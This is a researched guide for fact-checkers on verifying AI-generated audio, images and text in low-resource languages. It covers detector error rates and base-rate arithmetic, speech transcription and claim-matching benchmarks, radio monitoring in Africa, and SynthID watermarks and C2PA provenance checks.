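# Verifying AI-generated media in low-resource languages and under-resourced newsrooms

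## What newsrooms have to verify, and how errors are counted

Verification means establishing where a piece of material came from and whether it is what it appears to be, before a newsroom publishes it or warns the public about it. Because AI models can now clone voices and produce lifelike pictures and video, fact-checkers must consider for almost every item whether a model produced or altered it. Such material is called synthetic media, and the model behind it is its generator. A detector is software that scores a recording, picture, video or text for how likely it is to be synthetic. Much of the public data that researchers use to train and test speech detectors comes from a few widely used languages, so a newsroom that works in any other language does not know how well these tools will work for it.

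### Four questions about one voice note

In an ordinary case, a reporter receives a voice note two days before a regional election. It has passed through several WhatsApp groups, and nobody knows who recorded it. A man who sounds like one of the candidates says, in a language that few tools cover, that he is withdrawing and that his supporters should vote for a rival. The accompanying message reads "recorded last night at his house". Olga Yurkova, co-founder of the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that fake audio is easier and cheaper to make than fake video, gives the checker fewer contextual clues and can spread further in WhatsApp chats.

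In a similar case in November 2024, on the eve of the state election in Maharashtra, India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted four voice notes as proof that two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, had misappropriated bitcoins. According to Newslaundry's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole* (2024), the fact-checking site BOOM ran the clips through a detector and concluded that they were AI-made.

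An editor wants one answer, real or fake. The voice note raises four questions:

- Did an AI model make or alter the recording?
- Is the speaker the person he seems to be?
- Is the recording what its caption says, from last night and from his house?
- Is the claim true, and is the candidate really withdrawing?

Whether media is AI-generated and whether it is deceptive are separate questions that people often confuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute analysed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some candidates in India authorised AI portrayals of themselves, which *Generative Propaganda* (2025) calls "auth fakes". If a candidate approves a message in their cloned voice inviting people to a rally that will take place, the message is AI-generated but not deceptive.

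A human mimic can also impersonate a politician without AI, in which case a detector that finds no AI is working correctly. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes this worry about a leaked phone call in which a Georgian archimandrite, Dorote Yurashvili, appeared to retract his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts run by the human-rights organisation WITNESS, whether AI had made the audio and, separately, whether the speaker was the archimandrite. The usual way to identify a speaker is to compare the voice with recordings known to be of that person. The fact-check of the Maharashtra clips that The Wire carried compared the voice note with published interviews of Patole, and the voices did not match. There may be no such recordings of a village councillor who has never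 given an interview.

A genuine recording can still mislead if its caption is false. For example, if a candidate's withdrawal announcement from an earlier election is presented as new, analyzing the audio won't reveal the problem. Genuine material with a false caption or a crude edit is called a cheapfake, and making one requires no AI. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs a public tipline for suspicious items, encountered many cheapfakes during the 2024 election.

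Whether the candidate is withdrawing is often the easiest of the four questions to settle, because a reporter can call him and the election office. It is also the one voters care about. A newsroom can tell people that he is still running hours before it knows how the recording was made. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit also keeps these tasks separate. It told the World Economic Forum (2024) that its mandate is to verify items, not to fact-check them, so it attaches fact-checks from 12 partner media organisations to its assessments.

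Confusing the questions does most harm when the recording is genuine. In October 2026 the BJP accused Sanjay Raut, an opposition politician in Maharashtra, of using AI to fake an audio clip about a payment of 500 crore (5 billion) rupees to a protest leader. Raut's side answered that a BJP legislator had leaked it. Hindustan Times' *BJP alleges Sanjay Raut faked AI audio on ₹500 crore payout* (2026) reported that the clip was sent for forensic examination. The same clip could fit either account. Wojciak and anlen judge that false accusations of AI use are now growing faster than AI manipulation itself, and they find it far harder to show that something is authentic than to show that it is fake. In one of their cases, confirming a supposed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales required help from a native Spanish linguist, who listened to speech rhythm and grammar.

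### What "low-resource" means

The language of the voice note matters because software learns from examples. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or speech for training and testing software, but they apply the label by very different standards. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 computational linguistics papers and found the label, or one like it, applied to 1,073 languages. These languages have anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 such papers and found that missing data was the most common reason for the label. Other reasons were a shortage of native speakers or trained researchers, a language's absence from schools and government, and its speakers' limited say over the technology.

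In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) count a language as low-resource for speech if it has less than 100 hours of scripted speech in Common Voice 24.0, a public collection of recordings in many languages. By that rule, 45 of the 66 languages in their test are low-resource. They chose the cut-off only to make comparisons uniform and do not claim that anything changes at 100 hours.

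An older scheme, from Joshi and colleagues' *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), sorts languages into six classes by how much raw and human-annotated data they have. The classes run from "The Left-Behinds" (class 0) to "The Winners" (class 5). Warlpiri, an Australian language, is in class 0, isiZulu is in class 2, and English, Spanish and Arabic are in class 5. Massoud and Ahmadi checked the classes against their own index, which scores each language from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource. When they compared two languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96% of the time. But the classes explained only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone ranged from 0 to 60.

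Other researchers define low-resource languages by list. One convention counts a language as low-resource if it is not among the roughly 100 that mainstream web crawls and translation services support. A benchmark, meaning a fixed test set for comparing systems, may also put some languages on a high-resource list and the rest in a "long tail", so its result for "low-resource languages" depends on how the languages were divided.

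All these definitions classify whole languages, but a voice note is in a particular dialect. Spanish and Arabic are Winners in the six-class scheme, yet the experts of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force named Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, alongside Khmer, as varieties whose absence from training data limited their detection tools. Naming conventions also distort the classifications. Malay has about 250 million speakers if the whole Malay continuum is counted, but it scores only 24 on the index of Massoud and Ahmadi, largely because researchers file the data under Indonesian. The label is therefore a poor guide for a newsroom, which needs to know whether anyone has tested a given tool on the variety in question. Usually nobody has. Only 210 of the 8,168 languages in the index appear in any of the nine general language benchmarks it covers.

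### How common the problem is

In *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) counts at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted with deepfakes, AI imitations of real people, between December 2023 and December 2025. Women made up 74% of the cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor. The most common form uses a familiar face to scam people, according to RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*. RSF considers these cases only the visible part of the phenomenon. A count of reported cases is a minimum, and it probably falls well short where nobody is collecting reports.

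To judge how likely the next item in the inbox is to be synthetic, a reporter needs a base rate, the share of checked items that really are synthetic, rather than a count of victims. Measured base rates vary widely by channel. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, collected WhatsApp data from 3,547 volunteers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh between March and July 2024, including 2.1 million images. They screened a random tenth of the images with two AI models in turn, then had people review the 3,158 that were still suspect. About 0.7% of the images were AI-made, or 1.1% after correcting for those the models missed. Most of the AI-made images were greetings and devotional art. On X, by contrast, an earlier study cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) estimated that roughly 12% of images in posts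 about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-made.

Both figures describe images from 2024, and generators have become cheaper and better since, so today's shares are probably higher. Photorealistic images were also the hardest for the WhatsApp study's first filter to catch. It found 98% of test images from one generator and 49% from another. There is no comparable figure for voice notes. The gap between the channels can still be carried over, and it matters because the base rate determines how far a detector's alarm can be trusted.

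### How errors are counted

A detector gives each item a score and flags it as synthetic if the score meets a threshold that somebody has chosen. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer genuine items but misses more synthetic ones. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of synthetic items that the tool correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine, human-made items that it wrongly flags. A newsroom needs both rates, because a tool that flagged every item would have a TPR of 100%. Borodin and colleagues had only synthetic clips in their corpus, so they could report a TPR, which they called the "spoof rejection rate", but no FPR.

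Research papers often combine the two rates into one number, the equal error rate (EER). This is the error rate at the threshold where the tool is equally likely to flag a genuine item and to miss a synthetic one, so an EER of 10% means an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90%. To find that threshold, researchers need items they already know to be genuine or synthetic. A newsroom that downloads a tool gets a threshold that someone set on other recordings, perhaps in English, and the two error rates may be far from equal in the newsroom's own language.

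AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing tools, but it does not show whether a tool's threshold will work in a given language. Suppose every clip in a certain language, genuine or synthetic, scores 30 points higher than it would in English because its sounds differ from those in the tool's training data. The ranking within that language, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but at the old threshold the tool might flag nearly every genuine speaker. Calibration corrects this by resetting the threshold on local items of known origin until the false-positive rate is acceptable.

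None of these measures answers the editor's actual question, which is how likely a flagged item is to be synthetic. That quantity is precision, the share of flagged items that really are synthetic, and it depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

A detector's precision is the share of the items it flags that are actually synthetic. Consider a newsroom that checks 1,000 voice notes, of which 50 (5%) are synthetic, using a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The detector correctly flags 45 of the 50 synthetic notes and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct, so calling the tool "90% accurate" would mislead readers about how often its flags are right.

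Improving the TPR barely helps here. A detector that caught all 50 synthetic notes would still be right in only 34% of its flags, whereas cutting the FPR from 10% to 1% would lift precision to 83%. The base rate matters just as much, as the same detector shows at several base rates, among them the two measured for images:

| Base rate | Flagged items that are synthetic | Unflagged items that are synthetic |
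|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (WhatsApp images, Uttar Pradesh) | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 12% (images in US election posts on X) | 55% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

Newsrooms raise the base rate when they pre-select, checking only items that already look suspicious. In the earlier example of 1,000 voice notes, suppose reporters first find the original source of 850 genuine notes and an existing fact-check for 10 synthetic ones. That leaves 140 notes, 40 of them synthetic, a base rate of 29%. The same detector now flags 36 synthetic notes and 10 genuine ones. Precision rises from 32% to 78%, and the number of people wrongly accused of circulating a fake drops from 95 to 10.

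Pre-selection also has drawbacks. A clean result becomes less reliable as the base rate rises (right-hand column). At 50%, one unflagged item in ten is synthetic. The detector's own error rates may also get worse, because the items nobody can trace tend to be degraded. One alleged WhatsApp conversation of Morales's reached the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force as a recording of the audio playing on another device, and low quality and background noise consistently reduced the detectors' confidence. If the TPR on such material fell to 60% and the FPR rose to 30%, fewer than half of the flags would be right even at a base rate of 29%.

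### The order of the checks

The arithmetic is a reason to do the quick, language-independent checks before the statistical ones. For the voice note, reporters would immediately call the candidate and the election office, then search for the earliest copy of the recording and any existing fact-check of it. Next they would look for a watermark, a hidden signal that some generators put into their output, or a provenance record, signed data in the file about what made or edited it. Only if these checks don't settle the question should the note go to a detector, and the detector should be one that has been tried on genuine recordings in the same language. If the claim itself is still unresolved, reporters may be tempted to ask a language model about it, but the model's reliability in that language needs checking too. Any remaining questions go to forensic specialists, ideally with authentic recordings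 of the candidate and a colleague who speaks his dialect.

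## Tracing the item and finding earlier fact-checks

Calling the candidate and the election office can settle whether he is withdrawing, but not where the recording came from. His denial is weak evidence that the recording is fake, because a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording would deny it too. A reporter therefore has to trace the recording, and some ways of doing so depend on the web much more than others.

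### Tracing pictures, video and voice notes

A reverse image search uses a picture as the query instead of words. The search engine turns the picture into a numerical description, compares it with descriptions of pictures it has collected from the web, and lists pages that carry the same picture or a similar one. If a photo of "last night's riot" turns up on a news page from 2019, the caption is false, and the checker doesn't need to find out whether the photo is AI-generated. For a video, the checker first extracts key frames, the stills at each change of scene, and searches for those. The aim is to find the first post, which tends to have the best quality and the original caption. The reporter can then question the owner of the account that posted it.

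Geolocation tests whether a picture was taken in the claimed place. The checker notes visible features, such as a bend in the road, a radio mast and a line of hills, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images and street-level photographs.

These methods compare the item with material that has been posted online and indexed by a search engine, so they work less well where little has been posted or indexed. An empty result can mean that the picture is new, or that older copies circulated only in private groups that search engines do not cover. For a picture of central London, the first explanation is fairly likely, but for a picture of a small district town, an empty result is almost useless as evidence. Geolocation is less affected because satellite images cover small towns too, and where there are no street-level photographs, a correspondent who knows the town may recognise the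 market. Word searches are harder in many smaller languages because people leave out tone marks or spell a word several ways, so the checker has to try each spelling.

Voice notes are the hardest items to trace. Reverse image search doesn't work on them, and the common search engines have no equivalent for speech. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so nobody outside a chat can look up the first posting. *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) describes a note that fifty people hear aloud in a minibus and that reaches another hundred phones before any fact-checker knows it exists. A reporter can still ask each person who forwarded a note where and when they got it, which is slow but works in any language.

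Comparing a clip with known recordings can also show that it is recycled, since the "withdrawal" may be a sentence cut from an old speech. Here too, the original may be offline, in a local radio station's files or a party's recordings of its rallies. A newsroom that keeps its interview tapes may also find originals that a search engine would miss.

If none of this works, the reporter can search for the claim itself to see whether another fact-checker has already checked it. For a voice note, the reporter needs to transcribe the words first.

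### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition software produces a transcript. Its standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which compares the transcript with a correct one made by a person:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Added words count as errors, so the error rate can exceed 100%. Bao (2026) notes in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* that the best systems have single-digit rates on clean, read-aloud English.

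*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test outside English, ran 52 openly available models on 199,438 recorded utterances in 39 African languages. The best model had a median WER of 32%. It was a version of Omnilingual ASR, a model family that covers more than 1,600 languages. Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had a median WER of 98%, so its transcripts were useless in most of these languages. A newsroom therefore needs to know which model a transcription tool uses, since a tool that works well in English or French may be unusable in Kamba.

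Tests on single languages give a similar picture, although each used its own recordings and the figures are not strictly comparable:

| Language | System | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 39 African languages (median) | Omnilingual ASR, best version | 32% |
| 39 African languages (median) | Whisper large-v3 | 98% |
| Ewe | Whisper medium, trained further on Ewe | 38% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | English model, no further training | 74% |
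| Nigerian Pidgin | Multilingual model trained on local recordings | 30% |
| Yoruba | Multilingual speech model | 79% |

The Ewe figure comes from Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, who pooled 174 hours of speech, to their knowledge the largest Ewe collection for this purpose. Even small amounts of local data can help a lot. *Towards End-to-End Training of Automatic Speech Recognition for Nigerian Pidgin* used only 4,277 recorded utterances for training and testing combined.

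Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, found that 79% of the words in automatic Yoruba transcripts were wrong, but only 31% of the characters. A word counts as wrong if one letter or tone mark is off, and tones were among the hardest features for the models. A Yoruba speaker might follow such a transcript without much trouble, but a search for exact words would fail on it.

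The models will probably do worse on voice notes than they did in these tests. Muchai and colleagues did not test the effect of noise, and they warn that some models may have trained on the same public recordings used to test them. A clip re-recorded from another phone's loudspeaker is very different from those recordings.

### Finding an earlier fact-check

Once the claim is in text, the newsroom can search for earlier fact-checks of it. Claim matching usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The newsroom, or a service it uses, runs the model in advance on every fact-check in a database. When a new claim arrives, the software converts it in the same way and returns the stored claims closest to it. Some systems use a second model to re-order the top results. If the embedding model was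 trained on several languages together, it can match a Hindi claim to an English fact-check without translation.

A person then judges whether the closest result is a match, or the system applies a similarity cut-off. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021), which studied a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election, counted two messages as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means the model's vectors for the two messages point in the same direction. The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches and is 1 at best, was 0.73 across seven languages but 0.85 on English and Hindi alone, so it was weaker in the other five.

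Embedding models have improved since. The main recent comparison is a competition that Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, organised around social media posts that professional fact-checkers had already linked to a fact-check. Each system returned ten candidates per post and succeeded if a correct one was among them. In one track the post and the fact-check shared a language, and in the other the system had to search fact-checks in all languages:

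| System | Same language | All languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 96% | 86% |
| E5-Large, a multilingual embedding model used as is | 86% | 64% |
| Keyword search on English translations | 81% | 60% |

The best entry found a match for every Malay post and 99% of the Thai ones, but only 92% of the English ones. This is mostly because it had far fewer fact-checks to search in Malay (686) and Thai (583) than in English (145,287), which made it much easier to get the right one into the top ten. Scores were generally lower for Turkish and Polish, for which the teams had no training examples, and these scores are a better guide to how well such systems would work in a new language.

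The cross-language track mainly tested whether a system could find fact-checks written in English. Hindi posts with English fact-checks make up 44% of its 5,322 pairs, and only 90 pairs join two different languages other than English. No language native to sub-Saharan Africa appears in either track. It is unknown how well the winning systems would match a Hausa voice note to a French fact-check from Niger.

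The competition also left out two everyday newsroom problems. Every post in it had a matching fact-check, but many real claims have none, and for those a system that always returns ten results will return ten wrong ones. About 15% of the links in the underlying data also depend on a picture or video, so they could not be matched from text alone.

Later work covers more languages, but the gap remains. Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, tested 47 languages and 283 language combinations, and again found matching across languages harder than matching in general. They got their best results by having a large language model re-order the candidates. But they kept only languages with at least 180 posts, which excludes the languages where the problem is worst. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes the latest round of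 a long-running fact-checking competition. Its multilingual tasks cover Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, and the organisers leave low-resource languages for later.

A language model can also judge whether a fact-check matches a post. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested six open models on 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. The best score was 85 out of 100 when both texts were in the same language and 78 when they were not. When the prompt was a bare question, writing it in the local language instead of English often lowered the scores, by 9 points for one model. Adding a short description of the task closed most of that gap. In a separate test of embedding models, some fact-checks came up repeatedly for unrelated posts, so a checker who keeps seeing the same one has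 reason to suspect the software before concluding that the rumour is back.

For African languages, the closest evidence comes from a related task, finding documents that support or refute a claim. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten African languages and English, scoring each model from 0 to 1 by how near the top of its results it placed the right documents. On news and cultural topics, the model that did best across the African languages averaged 0.53 in them, with isiZulu and Twi lowest at about 0.45, and scored 0.74 in English. On health topics, where the same documents existed in all eleven languages, scores fell by roughly 50–70% when a model also had to find the versions in other languages. Part of that drop comes from the stricter target, but it still suggests that a Wolof query may fail to find a fact-check in Amharic.

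Software can find only fact-checks that already exist. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims from 2019 to early 2024 in 51 languages. English accounts for 31.6% of them and Arabic for 13.7%, while the 42 smallest languages share 17.2%, an average of fewer than 900 claims each. A global rumour about vaccines may well have a useful English fact-check, but a rumour about a regional candidate almost certainly has none outside the candidate's own country, and perhaps none at all.

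### How one wrong name loses a match

Speech recognition and claim matching are usually tested separately, but their errors compound. In Nigeria, the fact-checking organisation Dubawa built software to transcribe radio programmes. *Unmasking "Fake News"*, by Okewunmi, Akinremi and Anipah, reports that when a speaker said "Atiku did not pick Wike as his running mate", naming two well-known politicians, the transcript read "Article did not pick Wicket as his running mate."

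Two of the nine words are wrong, a WER of 22%, which is good by the usual measure and better than the best median in the test of 39 African languages. But the two wrong words are the names. Suppose the newsroom's archive holds a fact-check about Atiku, Wike and the choice of running mate. A keyword search gives most weight to rare words, which here were the names, and the remaining words, "did not pick as his running mate", could apply to any candidate. An embedding model would probably place the sentence near other claims about running mates and fill the ten results with claims about other politicians. The checker sees nothing relevant, concludes that the claim is new, and either repeats the work or drops it.

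Bao measured this effect in English. Synthetic voices with American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents read out questions, Whisper transcribed them, and four systems searched for documents and answered. The Nigerian accent had the highest word error rate (WER) in every test, between 8% and 17%. Transcription errors almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one when a question's WER was under 5%, but they did so for 25–38% of questions with a WER above 20%. In the question set with the most names, 87–96% of the failures involved mistranscribed names. Replacing each of these with the closest-sounding name from the document collection recovered only a little of the loss.

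This study tested question answering rather than claim matching, in a language that Whisper handles well. The same mechanism should affect claim matching, and it will probably do more harm at error rates of 30% or more. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) warns that confidence scores alone are unreliable for spotting transcription errors, so a newsroom can't simply trust the words that the software marks as certain. A colleague who speaks the language can fix most of this in a minute by listening for the names of people, places and parties and typing them into the search in every spelling people use.

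### Radio leaves nothing to search

The lack of text matters most for radio. Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing* found that 59% of people in 38 African countries got news from radio every day or a few times a week in 2024/2025, compared with 53% for television and 50% for social media. Radio also reaches women, rural residents and poorer people better than other media. Its lead is shrinking, as regular listening fell 10 percentage points over a decade in the 28 countries surveyed throughout that period.

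Unless somebody records a live call-in show, a false claim made on it leaves no post to trace and no text to search, and a fact-checker hears about it only if a listener complains. Radio also spreads material from private chats to a much wider audience. Ohamadike writes that community stations often receive clips from listeners on WhatsApp and sometimes broadcast them unchecked. A producer on deadline may air a fake that a technical examination would have caught.

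Software can record and transcribe a station around the clock, though the transcripts will contain errors. On the data-centre graphics card that Muchai and colleagues used, the Omnilingual ASR version with the fewest character errors ran at 7.5 times the speed of speech, so a day of one station would take a little over three hours. A much smaller version would need about two minutes, but its median word error rate was 54%, compared with 34% for the larger one. The smaller version may be good enough for spotting that a topic has come up. A person needs to listen to the original before a newsroom quotes it, so a monitoring system has to keep the audio and the time of each passage along with the text.

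Dubawa, a project of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) in Abuja, set out to build such a system for Nigeria and Ghana. According to Dubawa, the system was one of 34 projects in 17 countries that shared $3.2 million in funding. The software records chosen programmes on a schedule, sends the audio to Ajala.ai, a transcription service for African languages and accents, and passes the text to a language model trained to pick out sentences worth checking. Human fact-checkers then take over. To develop the system, the team recorded 390 hours of four programmes, two in each country.

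The only accuracy figures come from the developers, Okewunmi and colleagues, who report that the claim-spotting model found 87% of the sentences worth checking and that 88% of the sentences it flagged were worth checking. These figures are weak evidence of how well the model would work on radio. Of the 8,226 sentences in their data, 7,976 came from an existing collection drawn from conventional media, including debates. The 250 from radio were all claims, so they included none of the greetings, adverts or small talk that the model would have to ignore in a real broadcast. About 27% of the sentences were worth checking, which is surely more than on a phone-in show. If one radio sentence in twenty were worth checking, the same error rates would make roughly half of the flags wrong.

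The poster gives no word error rate for the transcripts and does not list the languages of the programmes. It does report that Ajala.ai has trouble with names, that poor audio makes the transcripts worse, and that errors at one stage make the next stage worse. A newsroom considering the tool for Hausa or Twi, for example, would have to run its own tests. JournalismAI's *ICIR* describes how the International Centre for Investigative Reporting, a Nigerian newsroom with 21 to 50 staff, chose to develop its own software, which transcribes recordings and translates them into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

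### Dubawa's chatbot

In May 2024 Dubawa launched a chatbot alongside the audio tool. A user types a claim on Dubawa's website or in WhatsApp and gets a verdict. The chatbot matches the claim against Dubawa's database of published fact-checks and also uses a language model to search the web, which GIJN notes lets it deal with recent events. If trusted media and a fact-check disagree, the chatbot follows the fact-check, according to CJID's innovation lead, Monsur Hussain.

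Most of what is known about the chatbot's use comes from its makers. In an early account by Dubawa, Hussain reported over 1,100 requests from more than 250 users, and the organisation named low engagement as a major problem. By July 2026, according to Ismail's *Building AI That Knows Africa*, he was reporting more than 6,000 claims and use in over 32 African countries. That still averages only about eight claims a day since the launch. Neither account gives the share of verdicts that were right. The only outside check on record is a single question in a launch report carried by allAfrica. The chatbot correctly said that Lamido Sanusi had been reinstated hours earlier, and Meta's assistant did not.

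The makers acknowledge that language is the weak point. Hussain told Dubawa that much work remained before the technology could serve people in their local languages, and he named Arabic and French among the planned additions. Dubawa's website publishes fact-checks in Hausa, Igbo, Krio and Yoruba, four languages that the international competitions leave out. A claim-matching system could search those articles, but only if it first gets the names right.

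## Checking for watermarks and provenance records

When tracing turns up no earlier copy of an item and no fact-check of it, the file may still show where it came from. Several AI companies now mark what their models produce with a watermark, a provenance record or both. A watermark is embedded in the pixels of a picture, the frequencies of a recording or the choice of words in a text, and only software with the matching key can find it. A provenance record is stored in the file's metadata, along with details such as the date and the camera model. Either check takes a few minutes. Language should make little difference when checking a picture or a recording, but it makes a large difference for text.

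### A found mark and a missing one

The watermark journalists are most likely to encounter is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 Google opened its checking site, the SynthID Detector, to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The user uploads a picture, video or audio clip, and the site shows either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio it also shows which stretches carry the mark, which should help when someone has spliced ten synthetic seconds into a genuine speech. The site recognises the marks of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao. Support for Apple's marks is coming, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

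A detected mark is close to proof that a model from one of these companies made or altered the file. Google says in the site's FAQ that the tool can, very rarely, detect a mark in an unmarked file, but it gives no error rates there. In October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their checker for a related image watermark caught 99.72% of marked images under the worst distortions they tried, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Google ran that test itself, and only on images, so it doesn't show how well detection works on voice notes.

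"Made or altered" covers many uses of AI. A radio station that cleans up a noisy interview with an AI tool may end up with a marked file, and so may a party that dubs its candidate into a second language with his consent. For the voice note about the withdrawing candidate, a mark would show only that AI was used to make or alter the recording.

A missing mark proves much less, because the file may come from a generator without SynthID, and anyone who runs an openly available voice model on their own computer can skip the marking step. InfoQ (2026) listed ElevenLabs, a company best known for cloned voices, among SynthID adopters in May, but ElevenLabs is not one of the four companies whose marks the site recognises. The broadcasters' association EBU also warns of tools that claim to remove SynthID marks.

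A file can lose its watermark on the way to the newsroom even if no one tries to remove it. Google warns that heavy compression and editing make the check less accurate, which is a problem for a voice note re-recorded from another phone. Google advises uploading the best copy available, so a reporter who has traced the note back to its first recipients should ask them for the file.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30% of the items that reach this stage are synthetic, that a third of those come from generators whose marks the site can read, and that 90% of those marks are still readable. Out of 1,000 items, 300 are synthetic and the site finds a mark in 90 of them. Even if it wrongly reports a mark in one genuine item in a thousand, about 99% of the items it flags are synthetic. About 910 items come back clean, and 210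 of those are synthetic. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that an item is synthetic only from 30% to 23%, which is not enough to call it genuine.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for checks inside its Gemini app, says that if no watermark is detected, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture or video. This claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges later on the page that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

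### Signed records

Provenance records follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and companies usually call them Content Credentials. When a program that uses the standard makes or edits a file, it records what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs both with the company's secret key. Viewing software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has changed the content without updating the record, the fingerprints no longer match and the software reports an error.

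Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard, so a provenance record can also support a genuine picture, which no AI watermark can do. If a politician dismisses a real photograph as AI, the photographer's original with a valid record from the camera is good evidence against that claim. But the record covers only what the signing device did, so a camera pointed at a screen will sign a photograph of a fake.

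The scheme is weak because the record sits beside the content. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a file can lose its record when someone converts, re-saves or screenshots it. Messaging apps do much of this automatically. WhatsApp compresses a photo sent in the ordinary way and drops its metadata, but leaves a photo sent as a document unchanged. A forwarded picture will therefore rarely have a record, and the newsroom's best chance of finding one is to ask whoever first posted the picture to send the original as a document.

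An error message doesn't prove tampering either. Gemini accepts only records in version 2.2 of the standard or later, from products on an approved list, and it can't read records stored online instead of in the file. It may therefore mark an authentic picture from older software as invalid.

More files will carry marks as new laws take effect. The EU's marking rules came into force on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content*). *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) also cites rules in California and India. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI began marking text in the EU in October 2026, so a ChatGPT text from Nairobi or Dhaka probably has no mark.

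### What a newsroom can use at the end of 2026

Until October the SynthID site was open only to selected testers. To get in, journalists had to fill in Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* from a company e-mail address, and Google refused Gmail and Yahoo accounts. That shut out freelancers and any newsroom too small to have its own mail domain. The main checks are now easier to reach:

| Check | Marks it reads | Media | Who can use it |
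|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector site | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio | Anyone who signs in, with daily limits |
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks; C2PA records | Images, video under 90 seconds, audio under an hour | Signed-in users, about 10 checks a day for each type |
| OpenAI's checker | Marks in OpenAI's output | Images, audio | Anyone; developers can build it into software |
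| Claude Content Checker | C2PA records from Claude | Files, such as PNG and JPEG images | Anyone, free of charge |
| Claude watermark detection | Claude's text watermark | Text | Organisations that apply, including media and fact-checkers |

The SynthID site accepts 20 file formats, including OGG, the container WhatsApp uses for voice notes. Some phones save these notes with the ending .opus, so the reporter may have to rename the file. Google bans automated bulk checking on the site, so a tipline can't run every incoming clip through it. Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a signature of each for 24 hours, which a reporter with a sensitive source should know before uploading.

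According to Google, Gemini can check images and videos in all the languages and countries that the app supports. A reporter can ask it in plain words whether Google's AI made a clip. But Gemini's answer combines a scan for the SynthID watermark with the model's own reasoning, and only the SynthID result is a measurement.

Google gives no accuracy rates with the site, so a newsroom can't look up how reliably the audio watermark can be detected in Hausa compared with English. The watermark is in the sound's frequencies and doesn't depend on the words spoken, so the condition of the recording should matter more than the language. A newsroom can test this by making a few clips in local languages with a tool that adds the watermark, forwarding them through WhatsApp and checking whether the watermark is still detectable in the copies that arrive.

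### How a text watermark works

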